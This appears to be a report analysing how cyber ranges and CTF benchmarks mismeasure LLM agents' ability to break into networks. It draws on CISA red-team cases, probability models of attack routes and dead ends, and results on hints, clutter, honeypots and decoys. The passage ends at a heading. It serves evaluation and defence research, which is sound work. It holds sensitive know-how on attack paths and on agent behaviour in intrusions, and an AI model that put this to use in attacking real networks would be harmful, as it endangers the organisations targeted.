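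The objectives also differed, because nobody had made sure that a route to the control devices existed. A skilled team worked for three months without finding one, which may mean that the network was well separated or that the team missed something.

The team had help that a criminal wouldn't get. Contacts inside the organisation told them which systems were sensitive and which address ranges to target. The defenders eventually agreed to stop blocking the team and only report what they saw, so it's unclear how much of the later route the team could have completed otherwise.

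### Different routes to the same place

CISA's 2026 report allows a rough comparison between two organisations' networks, because the red team attacked both at the same time with similar methods. At the government services body, the red team sent emails from an internal address, entered four workstations, and used the certificate weakness to take over the domain. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the water utility's staff isolated the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes, which ended that route.

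CISA's contacts at the utility then ran the team's program on an ordinary machine so that the test could continue. On that machine, the team found a readable password in a configuration file of the software that managed the company's computers. The password's account had rights over a domain controller, and the team took over the domain after all. The team gained control of both networks, by routes that had little in common after the first emails.

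The utility also had a route that the team could not complete. Paganini describes how saved connection files led the team to a gateway between the office network and the industrial control systems. The team logged in to the gateway with credentials from another server. But the gateway had no outward internet access, so the team's program couldn't call back, and the defenders isolated the machine. A map of accounts and permissions would show a working route to the gateway, but it may not include the network rule that blocked the program.

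At the federal agency that CISA assessed, the team took over an entire section of the network that ran on Solaris, an operating system for servers, but found no credentials there that would get it into the Windows section. The team got into that section through malicious emails, which it had been trying in parallel. An agent that judged its progress by the number of machines it controlled might have stayed in the Solaris section for a long time.

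Reports like these make the work look tidier than it was. CISA writes them to teach defenders, so a failed attempt is most likely to appear if it offers a lesson, as the blocked emails did. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* gives the number of keys the team collected, but not how many gave no access or how many hours the team spent on leads it dropped. It also groups the steps by purpose, which makes the route look more deliberate than it may have felt at the time.

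Even when a report mentions a failure, it may be unclear whether the route was a dead end. In a 2022 CISA assessment of an organisation with several sites, multifactor authentication kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team also had what CISA calls a viable plan for reaching another, but ran out of time before finding out whether it would work.

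## Why the bias can run in either direction

A neglected network gives an intruder more routes than a designed one, but also more to search. The extra routes make success more likely and the extra searching makes it less likely, so a designed network can understate or overstate an agent's ability, depending on which effect is larger.

A small model shows how this works. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. It has five quantities:

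- *p* is the chance that the agent completes one step of a route.
- *n* is the number of steps in a route.
- *m* is the number of routes to the objective.
- *N* is the number of plausible leads at a point where the agent has to choose.
- *c* is the cost of examining one lead, in tool calls (a tool call is a single command or other action by the agent).

### One clean route and fifty messy ones

An agent completes a route only if it completes every step. If each of the *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes the route with probability *pⁿ*. On a designed chain, *p* should be high because the builder has supplied whatever each step needs. With *p* = 0.9 and eight steps, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

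Steps on a working network are less dependable. A password may have expired, or a firewall may block the one connection that an exploit needs. If *p* falls to 0.6, an eight-step route succeeds with probability 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017, or about once in 60 attempts.

But a working network may have many such routes, and the agent needs only one of them. The chance that at least one of *m* independent routes works is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᵐ. With fifty routes, the chance is about 0.57, so the agent does better on the messy network than on the clean one, and the range understates its ability. If the same agent, tested on the same networks, runs out of budget after ten routes, the chance is about 0.16, and the range overstates its ability.

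### Steps that every route shares

Fifty routes through one company are unlikely to be independent. For instance, all four routes through Marlow's working network depend on the same spreadsheet. *FASHION* (2019), a paper on configuring virtual networks securely, notes that paths in an attack graph often overlap, but that researchers tend to assume independence because it makes the calculation much easier.

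Suppose that all fifty routes start with the same step, which succeeds with probability 0.3, and that the other seven steps still succeed with probability 0.6 each. Overall success is then

0.3 × [1 − (1 − 0.6⁷)⁵⁰] ≈ 0.23,

which is less than half of the earlier 0.57. Part of the drop comes from the first step being harder than before. If the shared step were as easy as the others, at 0.6, overall success would be about 0.45.

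Adding routes helps little when they all share a difficult step. Having a hundred routes instead of fifty would raise the chance of success from 0.23 to 0.28, and no number of routes could raise it above 0.3. Doubling the chance of getting through the shared step would double the overall chance of success. A network's bottlenecks therefore better indicate how hard it is to break into than its number of routes. Bottlenecks seem to be common, judging by the networks Powell and Nguyen's team studied.

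Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, measure the same effect as "resistance", the effort an attack takes. They add the resistances of consecutive steps and combine alternative routes like parallel resistors in a circuit, so every extra route lowers the total a little. In their example, three routes to full control of a machine have resistances of 13, 16 and 23, and all three end with the same difficult exploit, which accounts for 10 points on each. Accounting for this overlap gives the network a resistance of 11.9, so the two additional routes make the attack only slightly easier than the best route alone. If the routes were separate, the resistance would be about 5.5.

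Sharing can also help the attacker, who has to complete the shared step only once. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, give an example in which success is worth less the longer it takes. The attacker can choose either a slow attack that always works or a faster first step that opens up twenty quick attacks, each with a 10% chance of success. An attacker who plans as if each quick attack needed its own first step will choose the slow attack, which is worth 0.0821. One who realises that a single first step opens all twenty gets 0.1769, more than twice as much. An easy shared step therefore helps an agent on a tight budget, while a hard one limits what an agent can achieve on any budget.

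### What dead ends cost

So far the agent has gone straight from one step to the next, but in practice it also has to work out which of its findings will lead to the next step. Suppose that exactly one of *N* leads is good, that the agent examines them in random order, and that it recognises the good one when it reaches it. The good lead is equally likely to be in any position, so the agent examines (*N* + 1)/2 leads on average.

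At *c* = 30 calls per lead, the agent needs 45 calls on average to find the good lead among two and 315 to find it among twenty. It is no worse at hacking with twenty leads, and it still finds the good one eventually if it has the time.

Most tests stop the agent at some point, though. Jiang and colleagues ended each attempt after 300 turns or one hour. Under a limit of 300 calls, the model's agent can examine ten leads. It always finds the good lead when there are two, but only half the time when there are twenty. The tester records the other half as failures, although the agent could have completed the step.

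The losses multiply along a route. An agent needs at most 16 examinations, or 480 calls, to complete an eight-step chain with two leads at each step, so a limit of 480 calls never stops it. With twenty leads at each step, its chance of finding all eight good leads within 480 calls is about one in two million. No real agent searches this blindly, but the example shows how a budget that is ample for a network with few leads can be far too small when there are many.

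A working network may also have several good leads at the same point. If *g* of the *N* leads are good, the agent examines (*N* + 1)/(*g* + 1) of them on average to find one. With four good leads among twenty, that is 4.2 examinations, or 126 calls. Thirteen of the twenty would have to be good for the search to take as few calls as on the tidy network. The proportion of useless leads is therefore what slows the agent down, and a network with many useless leads can still be quick to search if it also has many good ones.

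### When a range overstates success

These pieces combine into a single comparison. Let *D* be the agent's success on the designed range. On the working network, let *b* be the chance of getting through the steps that all routes share, *q* the chance of completing the rest of any one route, and *k* the number of routes the agent can afford to try. Its success on the working network is then

*W* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ].

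The range overstates ability if *D* is greater than *W* and understates it if *D* is smaller.

If *b* is no greater than *D*, the range overstates ability however many routes the network has. If *b* is greater than *D*, the range understates ability once *k* exceeds ln(1 − *D*/*b*) / ln(1 − *q*). With fifty independent routes, *b* is 1 and the threshold is just over 33, so the range understates ability only if the agent can try at least 34 of them. The table compares that case with one in which all routes share a first step that succeeds with probability 0.3. The agent's success on the designed range is 0.43 in both cases.

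| Routes the agent can try | Success, independent routes | Success, shared first step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 34 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Dead ends affect the success rate through *k*. When each step succeeds with probability 0.6, the agent gets stuck early on most routes and attempts only about 2.5 steps per route. With two leads at each step, a route takes about 110 calls, so a budget of 5,600 calls covers fifty routes. With twenty leads at each step, a route takes about 775 calls, so the same budget covers only seven routes, and success on the working network falls from 0.57 to about 0.11.

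Designed ranges should therefore overstate ability most for agents with small budgets, on networks that are cluttered or have a hard bottleneck. They should understate ability for agents with enough budget to keep trying, on networks with many routes and an easy way in. Neglect can produce either kind of network, because forgotten accounts add both routes and clutter.

### Budgets, teams and judgement

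A larger budget lets the agent try more routes on the working network, but the designed range has only one planted route. If the agent fails on that route because it doesn't know how to perform a step, more time won't help much. In that case, trying fifty routes instead of ten raises success on the working network from 0.16 to 0.57, while the range score stays at 0.43.

Failures from bad luck are different, because a second attempt may work. If the agent could try each step of the designed chain twice, with independent chances of success, its probability of completing the chain would rise from 0.43 to about 0.92. So whether a bigger budget shifts the bias towards understatement depends partly on why the agent was failing.

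The same is true of parallel agents. Five agents that each have time for ten routes can divide the fifty between them, for a combined success rate of 0.57. If they don't coordinate and each picks ten at random, they cover only about 34 different routes, and the rate falls to about 0.43. On the designed range, all five attack the same route. If they fail because they lack the same skill, they succeed or fail together and the rate stays at 0.43. If each fails independently by chance, at least one succeeds 94% of the time.

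Better judgement about leads helps mostly on the working network, because the designed one has few leads to judge. An agent that could rule out fifteen of twenty leads without trying them would need 90 calls to find the good one instead of 315. On a designed network with two leads at each step, perfect judgement would save only 15 calls per step.

In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche show that the effect of a new attack route depends on whether the attacker is willing to turn back. They mapped a network with about 700 users every day for 13 months, starting in June 1995, and calculated the average effort that two imaginary attackers would need. One can return to any option it passed over, while the other only continues from the last position it gained. A new route always reduces the first attacker's effort, but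 it can increase the second's, because the second attacker may follow it into a long detour and not turn back.

In a simple example using their formulas, a route has two steps that each take one unit of effort on average, for a total of 2. Adding a second route, with an equally easy first step followed by one that takes 10 units, lowers the average to 1.85 for the attacker who keeps options open and raises it to 6 for the attacker who never turns back. Something similar happened on the network itself in October 1995, when a user gave everyone else permission to edit the file that controlled who could log in to their account. This added routes to the system administrators' shared privileges, and the calculated effort fell for the first attacker and rose for the second.

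Ortalo and colleagues chose the difficulty of each step somewhat arbitrarily, and nobody carried out the attacks. Their formula for the first attacker also assumes that all available attacks are under way at once, so an extra option can never slow the attacker down. This describes a team of agents working in parallel better than a single agent that spends effort on every lead it examines.

Language-model agents have made both kinds of mistake. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, studied 200 failed runs by five agent systems. In 16% of the failures the agent had committed too early to one path and missed easier ones, and in 12% it had kept exploring without acting on what it found. Planning failures of all kinds, including these two, made up 58% of the total. When the researchers gave agents a way to estimate each task's difficulty,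 the rate of planning failures fell to 27%, while failures from missing tools or knowledge stayed the same.

Tung and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they tried two existing agent systems on a 46-machine exercise network, three times each. One never got in. It spent its time on minor weaknesses in a web server and rejected without testing an exploit that might have worked, because the version number didn't match. The other got in every time but kept losing its connection, and it searched only one of the internal address ranges. They blame poor decisions about what to try, since both systems could find machines and remember what they had found. Both studies used AI models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may choose better. If they do, the model implies their success on cluttered networks has risen faster than their range scores.

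General improvement in skill can have the same effect. Suppose a new agent completes clean steps with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9, and messy steps with probability 0.75 instead of 0.6. The range score rises from 0.43 to 0.66. If each agent has time to try ten independent routes, the success rate on the working network rises from 0.16 to 0.65. The range overstated the old agent's success rate by 0.27 but overstates the new agent's by only 0.01, although the range itself has not changed. A trend in range scores could therefore understate how quickly agents are improving against working networks, even if every individual score is too high.

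### How well the assumptions hold

The model gives every step the same chance of success. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that this is wrong even for designed chains. Their strongest agent, Kimi-K3, reached the first of three objectives in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%, so once it had reached one objective, it reached the next about 87% of the time. If every step had been as hard as the first, only about 40% of runs would have reached the third objective. The other three agents also did better on the later steps than on the first. One likely reason is that the runs that get past the first machine are disproportionately those on easier ranges or those in which the agent happened to be working well.

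*Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, criticises a related feature of some attack-graph models, in which a longer route always has a lower chance of success. This needn't be true when the steps differ. Ten steps through saved log-ins, at 0.98 each, succeed about 82% of the time, while two difficult exploits at 0.5 each succeed 25% of the time. The remedy is to multiply the chances of the individual steps instead of using *pⁿ*. The comparison between *D* and *W* still works, but a tester can't estimate either from the number of steps alone. (Where the hard step falls also affects any score that gives partial credit.)

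Routes can depend on each other even when they share no steps, because the same agent attempts them all. If an agent doesn't understand Windows certificates, it will fail on every route that uses them, so fifty such routes give it no better chance than one. Wang and colleagues point out that dependence can also help the attacker, since an exploit is usually easier the second time, when the attacker already has the tools and experience. Both effects make fifty routes behave like a smaller number of independent ones. That number could be very small on a network whose administrators repeat the same mistake everywhere.

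The assumption of random order is too pessimistic, because even a mediocre agent tries a file called "passwords" before a print queue. Formal research on attack graphs often assumes instead that the attacker always makes the best choice. Jha and colleagues calculate, for each state of access *s*, the highest chance *V*(*s*) that the attacker will eventually succeed from there. *V*(*s*) is the largest value among the possible next states where the attacker has a choice, and the average of those values, weighted by probability, where chance decides. The result is an upper limit on what an agent could achieve.

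An attacker would need to know the whole graph to choose this well. Ortalo and colleagues object that drawing the graph requires all the privileges in it, and someone who already has those doesn't need a route. Even an attacker who has the whole graph may not be able to find the best plan. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) proves that finding it is #P-hard when steps can fail, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network.

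Tan and colleagues found an efficient method for networks that can be built by joining smaller pieces end to end or side by side. It scores every available attack and always tries the one with the highest score. When the leads are independent and open nothing further, the best order is by chance of success per call. A lead with a 10% chance that takes 5 calls should come before one with a 40% chance that takes 60. But an unpromising lead can still deserve an early look if it opens many others, as the spreadsheet on Marlow's file server does.

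Leaving out detection inflates success more on the working network, where the agent makes many more attempts. Suppose each attempted step carries a 1% chance of detection, and detection ends the attack. On the designed chain, the agent attempts at most eight steps, so its success falls only from 0.43 to 0.40. On the working network, it may have to attempt more than a hundred steps to work through fifty messy routes, and its success falls from 0.57 to 0.34. Including detection therefore makes the range overstate the agent's ability instead of understating it. Adding more routes can't reverse this, because success on the working network levels off at 0.39.

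Measured success also depends on where defenders monitor the network. In an example with hypothetical probabilities, Jha and colleagues' attacker has a 0.2 chance of taking over a database server undetected, because the alarm system doesn't monitor traffic between two internal machines. Monitoring that connection reduces the chance to 0.025 without removing any weaknesses. Tan and colleagues also include lockouts, which permanently close off a step after a set number of failures. Either defence makes trial and error riskier, and agents rely on it far more on a cluttered network than on a designed chain.

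## What agents lose when clues are withheld and dead ends added

People seldom set tests that nobody can pass, so an agent given a task on a test network can assume that a route exists and can be completed in the time allowed. It can also assume that an odd file or service is probably there for a reason. These assumptions shorten the search on a designed attack chain, but they may not hold on a working network.

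### What a set task gives away

Suppose an agent has twenty leads and knows that exactly one of them is good. It has a reason to continue after each failure, and after nineteen it can be certain of the last lead. On a working network, there may be only an even chance that one of the twenty is good. After nineteen failures, the last lead then has about a 1 in 21 chance of working, and the agent might do better to look elsewhere.

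Knowing that a route exists also affects how an agent should interpret a failed exploit. If an attack on the old software on Marlow's built web server fails, the agent has probably made a mistake and should try again. On a working network, an administrator may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number, in which case trying again wastes time.

A time limit is also a clue. An agent with one hour can ignore a password that would take three days to crack, because the builder probably wouldn't have made the route depend on it. On a working network, the slow options may be the only ones. CISA's red team spent several weeks waiting for somebody to carry an infected computer into a closed network, without success.

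Odd files are useful clues on a range because the builder has removed most of the ordinary clutter. An agent that opens anything unusual on Marlow's built file server will soon find the script with the backup server's password. On a file server that people have used for years, unusual files are everywhere, and a spreadsheet useful to the agent looks like any other.

Agents don't always use such oddities well. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which gives agents partial credit on CTFs, found that they did better on common attack routines than on tasks that combine a broad search with unusual files or rarer attack paths.

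Some testers state these assumptions outright. Even at its no-hint level, *AgentCyberRange* instructs the agent to identify the exploitable entry point and not to spend equal effort on "hardened/decoy entries". An intruder at Marlow would not know whether an exploitable entry point existed. The instructions also tell the agent that it has 500 rounds and advise it to use as many as possible.

The range experiments described below all include a route or a flaw that the builders knew about, so they can't measure what an agent gains from knowing that a solution exists. They do measure the value of more specific clues, and some also measure how much the systems around the route hinder the agent.

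### The same machines with fewer hints

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took 33 CTF machines from an existing benchmark whose instructions contain hints, such as the entry point or how to exploit it, and cut the instructions down to the network's address range and the goal of obtaining the flag. The researchers ran two agent programs, each with two models that are now old, and counted a machine as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Without the hints, their own program, TermiAgent, fell from 15 machines solved to 8 with one model and from 15 to 10 with the other. An older program, VulnBot, fell from 9 to 3 and from 7 to 2. The machines stayed the same, so the missing hints are the obvious explanation for the drop.

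Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on RangeBench, a benchmark of the 1,148 ranges that RangeFactory accepted. Four models each attacked every range once under each condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. At the lowest level of information, the agent received only an entry address and an objective. The middle level added the network's layout. At the highest level, the agent was also told the target services and their known flaws, and was given any credentials the chain required. No level included instructions for the exploits.

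| Model | Address and objective only | With network layout | With services, flaws and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The layout added only 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points. The information in the last column roughly tripled every model's success.

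However, that column combines several kinds of help. The agent no longer has to find the weak service or work out what is wrong with it. It also receives credentials, which spare it some work rather than only guiding it. And because the flaws are public, a model may recall an attack from its training data once a flaw is named. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of this help, and that familiarity with the flaws may explain part of the gain.

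Their logs of Kimi-K3 show that missing information reduced the model's success more inside the network than at the edge. With only the address and objective, the model broke into the first machine in 46% of runs, compared with 74% when it had all the information. Among the runs that got in, 33% of the less informed ones finished the chain, compared with 76% of the fully informed ones.

Even fully informed agents reached the third objective less often than the first. Kimi-K3 had the smallest drop of the four models, from 73.8% of runs to 55.7%. The other three each fell by 21 to 22 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues point out that the later exploits may have been harder, or the agents may have lost track of a long attack. To tell which, they would need runs that start from a standard foothold further into the network.

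*AgentCyberRange* found a similar pattern on eight hand-built ranges, with three attempts per range and up to two hours for each. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's coding agent Codex, averaged 31.7% with only the entry address, 32.5% with the layout, and 46.3% when the instructions also named specific flaws, misconfigurations or the locations of leaked credentials. Four of the other five models did slightly worse with the layout than without it, probably by chance.

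So two separate benchmarks suggest that an agent gains little from a map of the network but a lot from a list of its weaknesses. One possible reason is that an agent can work out much of the map by scanning, but a scan rarely shows which service has a usable flaw.

The gap between 15.4% and 55.7% shows how much success depends on knowing where to look. A designed range supplies some of that knowledge indirectly, through information that links the steps of an attack and machines with little clutter, but none of these experiments measured how much. The gap doesn't measure how much ranges overstate ability, because most testers don't give agents a list of flaws.

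### More machines around one chain

The cleanest evidence about clutter also comes from RangeBench, which places each chain in four networks. These have about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines and differ only in their background systems. The table compares the smallest networks with the largest for agents that had all the information.

| Model | Success, 7 machines | Success, 50 machines | Median tool calls, 7 machines | Median tool calls, 50 machines |
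|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 104 | 177 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 110 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 114 | 198 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 70 | 106 |

Success rates fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, while tool calls rose by 51 to 74% and running time by 71 to 84%. The drop in percentage points was nearly the same for every model, so the weakest lost about a third of its successes and the strongest about a sixth.

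Some of the loss probably comes from the one-hour time limit. Kimi-K3's median run took 33 minutes in the smallest networks and 57 minutes in the largest. As with the searching discussed in the previous section, the agents may have been able to complete the chain with more time.

The drop is probably real, since success declined for every model at every increase in size, but its magnitude is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues give a margin of error of 16 percentage points either way, so the drop could in principle be zero, although this margin is very cautious.

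There are two reasons to think that clutter hinders agents more on a working network than it did in this comparison. First, the agents here knew which services to attack and could have ignored most of the other machines, yet they still made many more tool calls. Second, the background systems were not part of any attack path. An agent at Marlow would meet real weaknesses that lead nowhere, such as the print service, and these take longer to rule out than a machine with nothing wrong.

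However, every network still had only one intended chain of three sequential steps. Adding machines could make the task harder but never added another intended route. The experiment therefore tests the effect of clutter but not of multiple routes. On a working network, the same neglect often produces both. Marlow's forgotten test page, for example, is both another thing for an agent to examine and a way in.

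Mai and colleagues varied the clutter on single machines, each with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones, and got less consistent results. TermiAgent's success rate with the model DeepSeek-V3 fell from 62% with one harmless service to 48% with seven, but with Qwen3-30B it rose from 40% to 72%. Harmless services are unlikely to help an attacker. The rise more likely occurred because Mai and colleagues drew a separate random sample of machines at each level, and some samples may have contained easier flaws. RangeBench avoids this problem by reusing the same chains.

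### Forty targets without directions

In *CyberExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find their own targets. They put 40 web challenges from public CTF competitions on one virtual machine and didn't tell the agents where the vulnerable services were. Their program scans the machine and sends up to seven agents to each service, one after another. Each agent has a small budget, can ask to extend it, and leaves notes for the next.

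| Model | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Average rounds, solved services | Average rounds, unsolved services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 18 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 2 | 23 | 105 |
| GPT 5.2 | 6 | 4 | 59 | 153 |
| Qwen 3 | 3 | 14 | 297 | 1,053 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 3 | 462 | 1,800 |

No model recovered more than 9 of the 40 flags, and 14 of the 17 flags Qwen 3 submitted were wrong. In a CTF, a wrong flag does little harm because the grader rejects it. A working network has no grader, so an agent that mistook the empty table behind Marlow's retired reporting tool for the customer records might stop there.

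A correct flag doesn't prove that the agent broke in. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that an agent can also recall a public solution, look one up, or guess the flag, and that a grader that only compares flags will mark the challenge as solved in every case. The *CyberExplorer* challenges come from public competitions, so recall may have raised agents' scores on them.

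The agents spent 2.6 to 4.6 times as many rounds on services they failed to solve as on those they solved, and up to 5.1 times as much money. Rani and colleagues conclude that agents persist too long with wrong ideas. They may be right, but part of the difference comes from the rules, because a team stops when it finds a flag and may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. The comparison also counts 22 services as solved by GPT 5.2, although the model submitted only 6 correct flags.

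Rani and colleagues use "dead ends" for the services that the agents failed to solve, although all 40 were vulnerable. GPT 5.2's agents often gave up, while those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly ran out of money. Giving up may leave time for a better lead on a working network, but it throws away a possible success when the challenge is solvable, so a test of this kind can penalise a useful habit.

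Plausible findings were also a poor sign of progress. Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 16 security findings per unsolved service and 6 per solved one, and GPT 5.2 produced 13 and 5. A language model wrote and graded these findings, so some may be wrong. An agent that kept working wherever it found the most would often have stayed on a service it did not solve.

*CyberExplorer* can't show how much the missing directions lowered the agents' scores, because Rani and colleagues didn't run the same agents on the challenges one at a time. The scores may be low mostly because the challenges are hard. The program also confines each agent to a single service, which makes it hard to find a route that combines two. In a separate case study, where the agents had to upload a file through one service and run it through another, none of the three models completed the attack.

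They made one controlled comparison of ways to divide the budget. When they allowed Claude Opus 4.5 at most four agents per service, with $1.00 each, the number of services counted as solved rose from 10 to 15. When they allowed up to ten agents with $0.15 each, the number stayed at 10. They ran each setting only once, but the result suggests that frequent handovers can waste effort even when agents leave notes.

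### Pages the agents never opened

*AgentCyberRange* has a separate set of web tasks, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. Eighteen were undisclosed when the researchers found them, 56 were public, and the researchers added the other 36 themselves. The agents had 150 steps per application.

Given only an application's address, GPT-5.5 found an average of 16.1% of the vulnerabilities. When the instructions also listed the vulnerable pages, it found 32.1%. Adding the type of vulnerability raised this only to 33.0%. The vulnerabilities were the same each time, so this is good evidence that finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty.

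The logs are consistent with this. Agents mostly stayed on obvious pages and missed those that appear only after several actions, such as logging in and placing an order. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with hints, because vulnerabilities deep in an application may also be harder to exploit.

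The eight ranges in *AgentCyberRange* contain 156 machines, of which 43 belong to an attack chain and 113 are background systems. Agents spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. It is unknown how much this reduced their success, because there were no runs without the background systems.

On one range, GPT-5.5 dismissed a dead end, an empty data store at the entrance, and went on to break into several linked machines. On another, agents broke into a company wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the planted credentials that opened the next system. How much a designed range's clues help an agent therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the agent searches for them.

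### Honeypots and other deliberate dead ends

Defenders sometimes create dead ends on purpose, such as honeypots. A honeypot is a system with no business use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. It exploits an attacker's assumption that an interesting service must be part of the route. Some of the ranges in *AgentCyberRange* include honeypots, and agents triggered them repeatedly, although the paper gives no count.

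*Perry* (2025), a framework for experiments with deception, tested an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attacker stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 10 runs with each of three decoy strategies. That difference could easily be chance, but about 90% of the attacker's commands went to decoys, which is more telling.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), agents attacked web applications that had honeypots in front of them. In the later experiments, every exploit that the grader confirmed hit an isolated copy, and no real target was compromised. Much of this protection came from a router. Once the honeypots had identified an attacker, the router sent all of that attacker's further traffic to the copy, including exploits that worked.

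*Optional Traps* (2026) points out that defenders who install decoys may remove real weaknesses at the same time. A fall in attackers' success may then come from the repairs rather than the decoys, and few studies of AI attackers include a comparison network with the same repairs but no decoys.

The best-controlled decoy experiment used source code rather than networks. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first studied 300 logs of an agent looking for flaws in software. Checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as thinking of one. The agent suspected an average of 32 flaws per run and started checking 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of the checks it started. These figures support the idea that agents use more of their budget examining leads than finding them.

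Zhang and colleagues then added decoys to 33 software projects. Each decoy imitates a flaw from a real program but sits behind a condition that no input can meet. The defender holds a secret that makes this easy to prove, but an attacker who has only the code would have to solve a very hard mathematical problem to prove it. With the same budget as before, five models found 38.7–60.4% fewer real flaws and spent 30.6–51.5% of their output on decoys. When the researchers warned an agent that decoys might be present, it still had 37.2% fewer findings than an agent given the same warning but no decoys.

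The real flaws remained in the code, so the experiment isolates the effect of false leads. But it probably exaggerates the effect of accidental ones, because Zhang and colleagues made their decoys attractive and laborious to check, whereas nobody designed Marlow's print service to hold an attacker's attention.

Doubt can hinder people even when they can't tell which leads are false. *Rouxii* (2026) cites the Tularosa study of 130 professional red-teamers, in which those merely told that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort. An agent on a typical designed chain has little reason to suspect deception. If agents react as people do, trustworthy clues make a range easier in a way that can't be seen by counting its machines.

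### Do stronger models lose less?

In RangeBench, stronger models lost more percentage points when clues were withheld but kept a larger share of their success. Given only the address and objective, Kimi-K3 kept 28% of the success it had with full information, while GPT-5.6-Luna kept 19%. Kimi-K3's success in the largest networks was 83% of its success in the smallest, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-5.6-Luna's median run lasted only 27 minutes, so its larger relative loss may come partly from stopping early.

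*AgentCyberRange* shows no such pattern. On its ranges, GPT-5.5's score without hints was 68% of its score with the most hints, while for the much weaker GLM-5.1 the share was 78%. These shares are unreliable because results varied a lot between attempts. On the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 31 different vulnerabilities across three attempts, but found only 17 of them more than once.

The program around the model also matters. When Mai and colleagues withheld hints, DeepSeek-V3 kept 8 of its 15 successes with TermiAgent but only 3 of 9 with VulnBot. Without its memory system, which picks out the notes relevant to the next step, TermiAgent lost 79 of the 118 machines it had broken into with Qwen3-30B.

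The memory system seems to have helped at least as much on less crowded machines as on crowded ones. Without it, successes fell by a little over half on machines with eight services and by more than 70% on the rest. Mai and colleagues suggest that the system is especially important on crowded machines because the largest number of losses was on those with eight services, but those machines had also produced the most successes.

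Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results wouldn't show whether newer models depend less on clues, because the machines, hints and budgets also changed. None of these range experiments included the OpenAI models that solved AISI's hardened range. Testers could use RangeBench to compare how much successive generations of one model depend on clues, because the chains, the four network sizes and the three levels of information would stay the same.

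## How a single route can hide skill

Missing clues and dead ends lower an agent's score by making it search for longer, but a single planted route can lower the score even of an agent that wastes no time. If the agent can't do one step, it never reaches the steps after it, so the test doesn't measure how well it would have done them. This effect is called gating. An agent that can't break into the web server in Marlow's built network never gets to try the backup server's password, so it gets the same score whether or not it would have known how to use that password.

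On a working network, the agent may be able to work around a step it can't complete. If it can't get past the log-in on Marlow's forgotten test page, it can still enter through the file server's guest account.

### Ten steps, one of them hard

In a hypothetical test, an agent must complete a chain of ten steps in order. It has a 0.95 probability of completing each of nine steps and a 0.10 probability of completing the other. The agent's score is the average number of steps it completes before it gets stuck. This average is the sum of the probabilities that it completes at least one step, at least two steps, and so on up to ten.

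If the hard step comes third, those chances are 0.95, 0.90, 0.09, 0.09 and so on, and add up to about 2.5. If it comes last, they fall slowly to 0.63 at the ninth step, then drop to 0.06 at the tenth, and add up to about 7.1. The agent's skills are the same in both cases, and so is its chance of finishing the chain, which is 0.95⁹ × 0.10, or about 6%.

| Position of the hard step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
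|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 6% |
| Third | 2.5 | 6% |
| Last | 7.1 | 6% |
| Third, with a detour that works half the time | 5.2 | 35% |
| No hard step (all ten at 0.95) | 7.6 | 60% |

Gating can also reverse a ranking. An agent that completes each step with probability 0.75 averages 2.8 steps. It beats the first agent when the hard step comes third, even though it is worse at nine of the ten steps.

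For the same reason, an agent's measured improvement depends on where the hard step falls. Suppose a new version of the first agent learns only that step. Its average rises from 2.5 to 7.6 if the step comes third, but only from 7.1 to 7.6 if it comes last.

A tester could try to correct for gating by judging each step only on the attempts that reached it. With the hard step third, though, only 9% of attempts reach the fourth step, so there is a 39% chance that none of ten attempts will. The attempts that reach it may also be unusual ones that were already going well, as seemed likely on RangeBench.

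### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

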